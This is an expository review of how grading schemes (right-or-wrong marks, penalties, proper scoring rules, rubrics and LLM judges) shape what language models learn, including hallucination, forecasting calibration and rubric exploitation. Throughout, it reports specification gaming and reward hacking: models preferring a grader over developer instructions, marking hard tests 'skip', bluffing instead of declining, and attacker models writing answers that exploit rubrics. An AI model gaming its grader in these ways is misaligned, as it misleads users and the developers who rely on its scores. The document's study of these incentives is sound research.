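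A model can respond to a score and still follow its instructions. If a user asks for a "best prediction" and says it will be scored by absolute error, reporting the median is a sensible way to interpret an incomplete request. Responding to the score is specification gaming only when the response departs from what the user or developer wanted, which is easiest to establish when the instruction is clear.

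By this standard, the promise-breaking experiment is the strongest evidence that a model can prioritise a grader over its developers. The medical experiment also gave models a clear instruction that conflicted with the score, but it found little sign that they followed the score. The two results may be compatible, because the o3 versions lacked safety training and had learned their beliefs from thousands of documents, while GPT-5 and the other models in the medical experiment read a short notice in a prompt. The medical models may also have failed to work out that absolute error rewards extreme answers, which is harder than recognising that a grader prefers double quotation marks.

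A model can also score well at the expense of the task without any belief about its grader. For example, Højmark and colleagues describe a model that learns to mark difficult software tests as "skip". If this is only a habit, changing the model's beliefs about the grader would not affect it, and the grader gap could be close to zero. Such a model resembles the pessimist in Gneiting's simulation, who got the best score under absolute error by giving the same low forecast every day.

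## What do models learn from right-or-wrong marks and from scores for honest probabilities?

A model can also learn to guess, whatever it believes about its grader, if guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, adding "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

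The model is instructed to answer only if it knows, but the usual grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Suppose the model assigns its best answer a 40 per cent chance of being right. By that estimate, guessing earns 0.4 points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing scores higher even though it breaks the instruction.

Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong marking, declining to answer is never the best-scoring reply, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Some answer always has a chance of being right, while declining earns no points. Even a model with no information about a person's birthday scores an expected 1/365 of a point by naming a date.

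### Charging for wrong answers

A grader can remove the incentive to guess by deducting $k$ points for a wrong answer and leaving "I don't know" at 0. If the model is right with probability $p$, the expected mark for answering is

$$p - k(1-p)$$

This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, answering is therefore worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence. The guess that scored 0.4 points on average now scores $0.4 - 3 \times 0.6 = -1.4$.

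| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected mark at 40% confidence | Expected mark at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Partial credit for declining has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model scores best by answering only when it is more than 75 per cent confident. Some school and university entrance exams have long used penalties for wrong answers, and a rubric can include them as items with negative weight.

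The right penalty depends on the harm an error would do. An invented expansion of an acronym may waste a few minutes, but an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone. A penalty of 1 would encourage a model to guess in either case if it was 60 per cent sure.

### Why confident errors persist

Kalai and colleagues use this conflict to explain part of *hallucination*, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They begin with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. The training loss is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities for the next word. A model that has never seen someone's birthday should therefore spread its probability over all possible dates. Those probabilities are honest, but when the model writes a sentence, it picks one date and states it as a fact.

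Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing writing with the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. If a model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, its error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate on the simpler task, apart from small corrections. Facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to classify. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

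This part of the argument extends earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their earlier framework has no definition of truth beyond the source documents. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer proof separates valid statements from errors directly, but it assumes that someone has already decided which statements are valid.

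Developers could train the model later to decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluations discourage this, because developers choose models and methods partly by their scores on public benchmarks. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge with a ten-point scale. Its guidelines suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer may score higher than an honest "I don't know".

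A later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it makes almost four times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the average marks would be −0.56 for o4-mini and −0.05 for GPT-5-mini, and a model that declined every question would score higher than both.

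These figures show that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects what developers do. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a web summary of the 2025 paper, makes a more cautious claim than the paper's title. It says that hallucinations persist only "partly" because of evaluations and that evaluations do not directly cause them.

### Putting the penalty in the question

If the penalty for wrong answers were hidden, a model would not know how confident to be before answering. A model that answers whenever it is more than 50 per cent confident would score well under a penalty of 1 and badly under a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They also want established benchmarks to adopt this change, because developers can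 ignore a separate hallucination test if the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing.

GPT-5-mini had earlier scored lower than o4-mini because it declined to answer more questions. When the prompt included a statement that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5 per cent of questions and got 21.8 per cent right, compared with 20.2 per cent for o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether stating the rule would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers a question twice and declines if the answers disagree. They ran the test in February 2026 on four of the most capable models at the time. The table shows average marks without and with the safeguard.

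| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

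The first column shows that a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a safeguard that reduces errors. The third column is less persuasive because, when errors carried no penalty, Kalai and colleagues changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. The gains in that column therefore come from a different procedure, and we can learn little from them about whether accuracy scores can reward caution.

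The models did respond to the stated rule. Without the safeguard, all four scored higher under a penalty of 1 when they knew about the penalty. In the medical experiment by Yamin and colleagues, by contrast, announcing a score barely changed most models' answers. One likely reason is that this rule was much easier to act on. When there was no penalty, for example, the prompt also told the model never to decline, so the model didn't have to work out what to do from the score.

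Even though the models knew the rule, they were not cautious enough when errors carried large penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four averaged negative marks without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. They were overconfident, and rewording a question cannot fully correct that.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they use a chatbot. A model could learn when to decline in exams that state a threshold and still present guesses as facts in ordinary conversation. Their three categories also leave out many helpful responses, such as giving a partial answer, asking what the user meant or saying "I would guess". For example, a grader that counts "probably in autumn" as declining gives no extra credit for knowing the season.

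### Training with a mark for "I don't know"

A training experiment can test the causal claim more directly by changing only the mark for declining. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including declining. The other differed only in giving 0 for declining, which corresponds to a threshold of 50 per cent.

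Both versions used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a training method that samples several replies to the same question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a group contains one "I don't know" and three wrong answers. Under the two-valued reward, all four replies get −1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-valued reward, "I don't know" gets 0 and the wrong answers get −1. The average is −0.75, which puts "I don't know" 0.75 above it and the wrong answers 0.25 below.

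Now suppose two of the three answers are correct. The average under the three-valued reward is 0.25, and training makes declining *less* likely. The model therefore learns to decline when it is usually wrong and to answer when it is usually right. Under the two-valued reward, declining never scores above the average, so training never makes it more likely. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the two-valued reward quickly reduced declining to almost zero.

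The table shows Llama's results on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, when the model also received retrieved documents. The last column applies a penalty of 3 to the published percentages.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Average mark, penalty 1 | Average mark, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 0.05 | −0.82 |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 0.21 | −0.58 |
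| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 0.37 | −0.02 |

The three-valued reward led to half as many errors as the two-valued one, but accuracy was 3.7 percentage points lower. The accuracy gap was larger on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. There, 15.0 per cent of answers were correct under the three-valued reward and 26.1 per cent under the two-valued one. A developer ranked by accuracy would therefore have good reason to choose the model trained with the two-valued reward, even though it makes more errors.

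Wei and colleagues call the average mark with a penalty of 1 "truthfulness", but the three-valued reward also trains the model to increase this average. The last column shows that a user who needs a 75 per cent threshold would see little benefit from this model over one that always declines, because the model learned only as much caution as a penalty of 1 requires.

They also compared the three-valued reward with training a model to say "I don't know" on questions it had failed in all of 256 attempts. For Qwen without retrieved documents, this training led to slightly fewer errors on average across four benchmarks (11.3 per cent, against 12.9 with the reward), but also far fewer correct answers (9.8 per cent, against 18.6). The reward seems to have better preserved the correct answers the model could already give.

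This is good evidence that the mark given for declining to answer can itself determine whether a model learns to bluff. The models were small and the questions had short factual answers, so the size of the effect may differ for larger models or longer replies.

### One incentive, five forecasters

A grader can avoid choosing a threshold by asking the model for a probability and marking it with a proper scoring rule. Each user can then apply their own threshold to that probability. There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and in theory they all reward the same report, which is the model's honest probability.

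Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether different proper scoring rules produce the same model. They trained copies of gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events whose outcomes were already known, showing the copies only information from before each outcome. Every copy had the same data, settings and number of training steps, but a different proper scoring rule as its reward. The researchers then tested the copies on 965 new questions.

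The table shows the *calibration error*, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, measured within groups of similar forecasts. It also shows the Brier score and a ranking score, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't.

| Scoring rule used in training | Calibration error | Brier score | Ranking score |
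|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.735 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 |

All five improved on the untrained model, but calibration error was more than twice as high under the worst rule as under the best. Low calibration error does not always mean better forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1 per cent chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who gives 10 per cent to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and about 0.5 per cent to each of the others is less well calibrated but much more informative.

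### What a proper score does not guarantee

Under any proper scoring rule, reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, but the rules differ in how much they penalize a given error. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance and a model predicts 2 per cent. This error adds 0.0064 to the expected Brier score, the same as predicting 42 per cent when the chance is 50 per cent. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds about 6.5 times as much expected loss as the second. The Beta(8,8) score mainly penalizes errors near 50 per cent, so the first error adds almost nothing to it.

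With unlimited training, a flexible enough model could eliminate all these errors under any of the five rules. But Turtel and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, so each model had mainly corrected the errors its rule penalized most heavily. This may explain why Beta(8,8) had the worst calibration, since only 28.5 per cent of the test events happened and many forecasts were low.

Chance also plays a part, because each question has only one outcome. Suppose an event has a 30 per cent chance, and the model samples forecasts of 10, 30 and 50 per cent. Turtel and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that rewards each forecast by how far its score exceeds the group's average. With the Brier score, the rewards are:

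| Forecast | Event does not happen | Event happens | Average over both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.107 | −0.293 | −0.013 |
| 30% | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.027 |
| 50% | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.013 |

Suppose a model tries forecasts from 10 to 50 per cent, and the honest forecast lies in between. The honest forecast has the best average score, but it never scores highest on a single question. Training most strongly reinforces the 10 per cent forecast if the event doesn't happen and the 50 per cent forecast if it does. It favours the honest forecast only once these effects average out over many similar questions, and a limited training set may not contain enough of them.

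The training method can change which answer is best. Standard GRPO also divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. In this example, the average rewards would become +0.36 for the 10 per cent forecast, +0.22 for the honest one and −0.59 for the 50 per cent forecast. The Brier score is still proper, but training would now favour an underestimate. Turtel and colleagues left out this division to preserve the incentive for honesty.

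Their main comparison used only one training run per rule, so some of the differences may be luck. They repeated only two of the five rules, the logarithmic and the Brier, with three random seeds each. Calibration error ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 for the logarithmic rule and from 0.059 to 0.073 for the Brier rule, so the logarithmic rule's advantage probably isn't luck, though the ranges overlap slightly. The Brier-trained model's small lead in Brier score reversed in the repeated runs, where the logarithmic rule averaged 0.165 and the Brier rule 0.166. The models also wrote replies of very different lengths, from an average of 363 tokens under the spherical rule to 2,692 under Beta(8,8), so they did not all use the same amount of computation.

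Paleka and colleagues describe further ways a proper score can fail to reward honesty, including errors in the recorded outcomes. If 2 per cent of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, a model that believes an event has a 0.1 per cent chance gets the best expected score by stating about 2.1 per cent. This is because the score rewards an honest probability for the recorded outcome, which sometimes differs from what happened.

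Choosing only the top scorer can also reward gambling over honest forecasting. Suppose many questions depend on an election that could go either way. An honest forecaster allows for both results and gets a middling score. A forecaster who assumes that one candidate will win has a worse expected score but about a 50 per cent chance of an excellent one. A developer who tests many models and keeps the best may therefore select one that gambled and got lucky. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models behave this way.

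### The same forecasts in opposite orders

Two proper scores can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found an extreme case in forecasts of simulated worlds from the strategy game Freeciv. Some questions asked for the probability of crossing a threshold, such as whether the Romans' treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60. Others asked for a probability distribution over the treasury's size.

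They graded the threshold questions with the Brier score and the continuous questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. They then compared the results with each model's general capability, measured by an index of other benchmarks. More capable models did better on the threshold questions, with a rank correlation of +0.45, but worse on the continuous questions at the longest horizon, with a correlation of −0.42. The second estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.02.

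For the four quantities most prone to collapse, such as treasury and territory, Merrill and colleagues calculated threshold probabilities from the models' continuous forecasts and graded those instead. The same forecasts gave a correlation of +0.50 under the threshold score and −0.50 under the continuous score, so the difference did not come from how the researchers asked the questions.

Suppose, for example, that two models forecast how many coins a treasury will hold, and the threshold question is whether it will exceed 100. The first model gives equal chances to 50 and 200 coins. The second gives a 60 per cent chance to 50 coins and a 40 per cent chance to 5,000. The treasury turns out to hold 50. The second model has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.25 (lower is better for both scores), because it was more confident that the treasury would stay below 100, and the threshold question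 treats 200 and 5,000 coins as the same answer. But its continuous score is worse, 792 against 37.5, because its high estimate was so far from the actual number.

Merrill and colleagues found this pattern in quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly reverse. More capable models recognised the growth and extended it further, which raised the upper end of their forecasts. The correlation between capability and the continuous score was −0.62 in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially before an intervention, and +0.61 in a comparison case with linear growth and similar crashes.

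Real data gave similar results. Across 1,339 measles seasons in US states and territories between 1928 and 1962, more capable models made better continuous forecasts two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse ones 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Merrill and colleagues did not select these seasons for their severity, which makes the measles test especially useful. They chose their COVID-19, house price and hyperinflation examples knowing that the trend had broken, so those cases can't show how often the problem occurs. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no reversal.

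Knowing that a trend might break did not always improve a model's forecasts. In its forecasts of 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

Both scores, like squared error and QLIKE, give an accurate belief the best expected result, but they penalize inaccurate beliefs differently. A hospital that only needs to know whether cases will exceed its 500 beds could sensibly choose a model by its threshold score at 500. A health agency that orders vaccine doses in proportion to the forecast should not use that score, because the model that scores best might lead it to order far too many.

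## What does a rubric reward that the request did not ask for?

Graders can score a forecast against a later outcome, but to mark a diagnosis, a summary or a proof they usually have to read it. A rubric tells them what to look for. In its simplest form, it gives an answer $x$ the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ meets criterion } j \text{ given } y\}$$

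Here $y$ is the true answer, for questions that have one. Subtracting an answer's mark from the maximum gives a penalty, so a rubric is a grading loss, like squared error or exact matching. Anyone who can estimate each answer's chance of meeting each criterion can work out which answer scores best.

### Naming every cause

Suppose a driver asks a model to name the most likely cause of a breakdown. The model considers four causes, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so the correct reply names the first. The rubric's only item gives 10 points if the reply names the true cause.

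Naming the first cause earns 5 points on average, while naming all four always earns 10. A model that follows the instruction therefore averages half the marks of one that ignores it. The longer reply contains nothing false, but the driver can't tell from it which part to replace first.

The grader could deduct $c$ points for each wrong cause. Adding a cause with probability $p$ then changes the expected mark by

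$$10p - c(1-p)$$

This is positive when $p > c/(10+c)$, the same kind of threshold that determines whether a model should answer a question or say "I don't know". The table shows the expected marks.

| Penalty per wrong cause | Naming a cause pays above | One cause | Two causes | Three causes | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.5 | 6.8 | 7.45 | 7.0 |
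| 4 | 29% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 33% | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.75 | −5.0 |

A penalty of 4 still rewards naming two causes, and a penalty of 5 rewards naming one. But 5 does not work in every case, because if the probabilities were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, two causes would exceed the threshold. A penalty above 10 would never reward naming two causes, but with these probabilities the best reply would name none.

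This rubric is consistent for "name every cause whose probability exceeds the threshold", which is a reasonable request. But the driver asked for the most likely cause, and no value of $c$ makes the rubric consistent for that. If the grader accepts only one cause per reply, the rubric becomes exact matching, and the most likely cause is again the best answer.

### Rubric faults and judge faults

The formula assumes that the judge correctly decides whether an answer meets each criterion. When the judge is a language model, the loss depends on the judge as well as the rubric. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a judge and its rubric as a single measuring instrument in *PReMISE*, so one judge with two rubrics counts as two evaluators.

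A rubric-based grade can be wrong because the rubric measures the wrong thing. Even a perfect judge would then give the list of four causes full marks. The grade can also be wrong because the judge misapplies a sound rubric, for example by giving credit for a cause that the reply mentions only to rule out. A better judge would correct only the second error.

The boundary isn't always clear. Roy and colleagues imagine a rubric for helpful, factual and clear replies. In their example, a fluent reply promises customers 60 days to return a product, but the shop's policy allows 30. A careful judge should notice the error, but would be much less likely to miss it if a criterion required checking every date against the policy.

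### Full marks for an unsupported claim

Developers often ask a language model to write the rubric as well. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models as rubric writers on questions that require a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One question requires a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The answer must also be fully faithful to a set of documents, which report no prevention trials and give no such probability.

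A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave 15 points for stating one percentage, 15 for not hedging and 20 for giving the figure as 0.0 per cent, on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer that followed this reasoning scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents did not support any estimate scored 36. The judge applied the rubric as written, so the fault was in the rubric, which treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect.

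Qin and colleagues repeated the following procedure for each question and rubric writer:

1. The rubric writer saw the question and the documents.
2. Claude Opus 5 read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to get the highest mark, honest or not.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked that answer and a prepared honest one.
4. Claude Opus 5 checked the first answer against a *certificate*, a list of what an honest answer to the question may and may not claim.

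A rubric counted as exploited if the designed answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 questions, 8 per cent of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and 26 per cent of those written by GPT-5.4-mini were exploited, with the other nine models in between.

On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the rates ranged from 36 to 98 per cent. Rubrics based directly on the certificates were never exploited on these questions. This was almost guaranteed, because the same certificates determined which answers counted as violations, but it shows that a suitable rubric can exist, at least when the rubric's author already knows where the trap is.

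One crude rubric, used for all 45 questions, rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging. It was exploited 64 per cent of the time. More surprisingly, seven of the 11 models wrote rubrics that were exploited even more often. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can show an attacker what to fake, since a criterion such as "state the threshold" can be met with a made-up threshold. But the other four models' rubrics were exploited less often than the crude one, so detail is not always harmful.

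The absolute rates are uncertain because they depend on which model checks for violations. Using different checkers on the same set of 45 rubrics, answers and marks, Qin and colleagues found exploitation rates of 33, 67 and 76 per cent. The rates also come from an attacker who reads the rubric and tries to beat it.

A small experiment with 18 of the hard questions removed the attacker. A model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each question, and the judge picked the one with the highest mark. The chosen answer violated the certificate for 28 per cent of questions, compared with 44 per cent for an answer picked at random. The judge picked an honest answer for all 13 questions that had one, and the other five had no honest answer to pick. A flawed rubric can therefore still be useful when nobody is searching for the flaw, but training a model on the rubric's marks is a kind of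 search.

### Closing loopholes in a reusable rubric

Some rubrics apply to many requests, so one loophole can affect all of them. Roy and colleagues measured how easily an attacker could exploit each criterion in such rubrics. One language model wrote 500 answers designed to score highly on the criterion while violating its purpose. An answer counted as a success if the judge gave it at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model, which did not see the judge's score, confirmed the violation.

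Roy and colleagues extracted a set of criteria from human preferences between pairs of answers, and the attacks succeeded against it 46.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then used a language model to propose edits to the criteria, such as clauses about what not to reward and caps on the mark when an answer fails an essential requirement. The success rate fell to 36.0 per cent when they kept only edits that did not make judges disagree more on a development set. Without that restriction, it fell to 29.9 per cent, but the judges agreed with one another less.

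These figures are approximate because human annotators confirmed only 72.7 per cent of a sample of the violations the checking model reported. Even so, the audit shows why two common checks on a rubric can miss its loopholes.

The first check is whether different judges give the same marks. Roy and colleagues compared six rubric-writing methods. The method with the second-highest agreement between judges was the easiest to exploit, with a success rate of 51.7 per cent, and the method with the lowest agreement was the hardest, at 29.7 per cent. A rubric can be easy to exploit even when judges agree, because two judges who both give full marks to the list of four causes agree perfectly.

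The other check measures how often the marks match human preferences on ordinary answers. The edits that closed loopholes barely changed this accuracy, which went from 65.0 to 64.9 per cent. Ordinary answers seldom exploit a loophole, so they provide little evidence of whether one exists.

### One sentence in the judge's prompt

A judge can also apply a sound rubric in a way that produces a different loss. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models mark a university programming exam taken by 570 students. Two people had marked every script, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The models received a rubric, a reference solution and a short description of the kind of grader they should be.

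One version of the description told the model that it was a harsh teaching assistant who should award the lowest defensible mark for flawed work and "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." With this preamble, 14 of 17 open models missed the average human mark by at least 8 points. With a neutral description, only one model's error had been close to that large. Two of the 14, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, gave an average mark of zero, so a student could not have raised their mark from either by writing better code.

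In three models that Habibullah and colleagues examined more closely, calling the grader harsh changed the average error by less than 2 points, so the tone was not the cause. The sentence about partial credit was enough on its own to make two of the three stop grading. That sentence contradicted the rubric, which awarded partial credit, and the judges sometimes followed both. In two sets of marks that the researchers checked by hand, 20 and 43 per cent of the zeros came with an explanation listing the partial credit the student had earned.

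This conflict can't explain every failure. Removing the rubric's breakdown of partial marks should have resolved it, but doing so made the marks worse in all five model families tested.

Proprietary models were more robust. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and no other proprietary model's average error reached 8 points on this exam. On a second exam, with 1,038 students, the preamble made ten of the open models less accurate and seven more accurate. Those seven had been grading too generously, so the added severity cancelled some of their error. An instructor who looked only at the second exam might conclude that the preamble made these models apply the rubric properly.

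After further training on about 3,900 human-marked examples, five small open models marked about as accurately as a human grader, and harsh preambles changed their average error by at most 0.32 points.

### Credit for steps that depend on a mistake

A judge's leniency does harm when it is uneven, because it narrows the gap between good and bad answers. If the judge adds one point to every mark, the best-scoring answer stays the same and incentives don't change.

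Ospanov, Feng and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026). They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors, producing 48 proofs that experts graded from 0 to 7. Language models then graded the proofs using a reference solution and a detailed marking scheme. Of 20 model configurations, 18 graded too generously on average, by 1.0 point for GPT-5 and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro, which they studied more closely, was most lenient with weak proofs and graded perfect ones correctly.

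One proof began by defining the wrong graph, which made every later step meaningless, and the experts gave it 0. With the marking scheme, GPT-5 mini gave no points for the definition but gave partial credit for later steps that relied on it, averaging 5.6 over 16 attempts. Without the scheme, it labeled the first step a fatal flaw and averaged 0.75. Kimi K2.5 graded a worthless proof of the same problem, possibly the same proof, and gave it full marks in all 16 attempts with the scheme but averaged 0.69 without it.

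Ospanov and colleagues picked these examples because the gaps were unusually large, and on average the marking scheme brought models' grades closer to the experts'. But the grades from GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-8B were closer without it. Their explanation is that small models match the wording of each item to the proof and add up the points, while larger ones account for how an early mistake undermines later steps. Size can't fully explain the results, because Kimi K2.5, which Roy and colleagues also used as a judge, has about a trillion parameters, and Gemini 3 Pro made the same grading mistake on a proof that deserved 0.

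The rubric's form is partly at fault, because a weighted sum can't make credit for one step depend on another. Human graders add that condition themselves, so a scheme that works well for them may fail with a judge that reads each item separately. With such a judge, a student who can't solve the problem scores best by mentioning every theorem the scheme is likely to list. The rubric's author could remove this incentive by stating that later steps get no credit if the definition they rely on is wrong.

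Asking the same judge repeatedly did not help. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 proofs, so a majority vote repeated the same errors. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having the model argue for each possible grade and then rate the arguments. This reduced Gemini's average over-marking from 1.38 points to 0.34, but it made another model, Qwen3.5-27B, about a point too strict.

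### What a single mark leaves out

A judge model often assigns probability to several possible marks for an answer and must reduce that distribution to one number. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) note in *TRACT* that ordinary decoding approximately gives the most likely mark instead of the mean.

The choice between reporting the most likely mark and reporting the mean can determine whether a judge rewards bluffing, even with the same rubric and the same probabilities. Suppose a reply cites a study, and the judge assigns a 60 per cent probability that the study exists. The reply deserves 5 out of 5 if the study exists and 1 if it does not. A plainer reply without the citation certainly deserves 4. If the judge reports the most likely mark, the reply with the citation gets 5 and beats the plainer one. If the judge reports the mean, the reply with the citation gets $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times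 1 = 3.4$ and loses.

The effect grows when a judge adds up many criteria. Suppose it gives each of seven steps in a proof a 60 per cent chance of being correct, and awards a point for each step that is probably correct. It then awards all 7 points, although the expected number of correct steps is 4.2. If the steps' chances of being correct are independent, the chance that the whole proof is correct is below 3 per cent. This could contribute to the generous marks for olympiad proofs, although Ospanov and colleagues did not test it.

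In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked judges to mark answers on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5. They took the mean of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, and converted it back to the original scale. They then checked whether the marks agreed with the same judge's choices when it compared two answers directly. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of pairs in conflict fell from 23.3 to 14.9 per cent.

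Part of this improvement may come from breaking ties. Marks out of 5 are often equal, and the study counted equal marks as a conflict whenever the direct comparison had a winner. Even breaking ties at random would resolve about half of these conflicts.

Wang and colleagues also proved that two different distributions over marks can have the same most likely mark but different means, so the mean can preserve information that a single mark loses. Different distributions can also have the same mean. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both produce a mean of 3, although only the second result gives a reason to seek another opinion.

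A mean mark is also only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Chiang and colleagues compared several ways of using Mistral 7B, a small open model, as a judge on four sets of answers with reference marks. The untrained model's mean mark had an average correlation of 0.247 with the reference marks. Conventional training, in which the model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a single mark, raised the correlation to 0.557. Training the model to reason and to minimise the squared error of its mean mark gave a correlation of 0.650.

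Conventional training uses the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a judge gives to the correct mark. If an answer deserves 1, a judge that wrongly favours 5 gets the same penalty as one that wrongly favours 2, provided both give 1 the same probability. Although this score is proper, a judge with imperfect beliefs gets no extra penalty for large errors, which distort its mean mark.

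Reporting the mean can't correct a rubric that measures the wrong thing. If the judge in the ivermectin case was certain that the answer met every criterion, its mean mark would also have been 100.

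## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric?

Training on a rubric's marks can find its loopholes even if the model never reads the rubric. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, often 8 or 16.
2. A judge model decides which criteria each answer meets, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the answer's reward.
3. The training method, usually GRPO, reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.
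4. The process repeats with new requests for hundreds of steps.

The model is usually given only the request, so it learns about the rubric by trial and error. If an answer that lists an extra cause of a breakdown happens to score higher than the others in its group, the model will list extra causes slightly more often. This procedure doesn't check whether answers with higher scores are better, so researchers need a second measure of quality.

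### When the training judge gives too much credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. They also used a panel of three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on training. On a sample of answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent in both fields.

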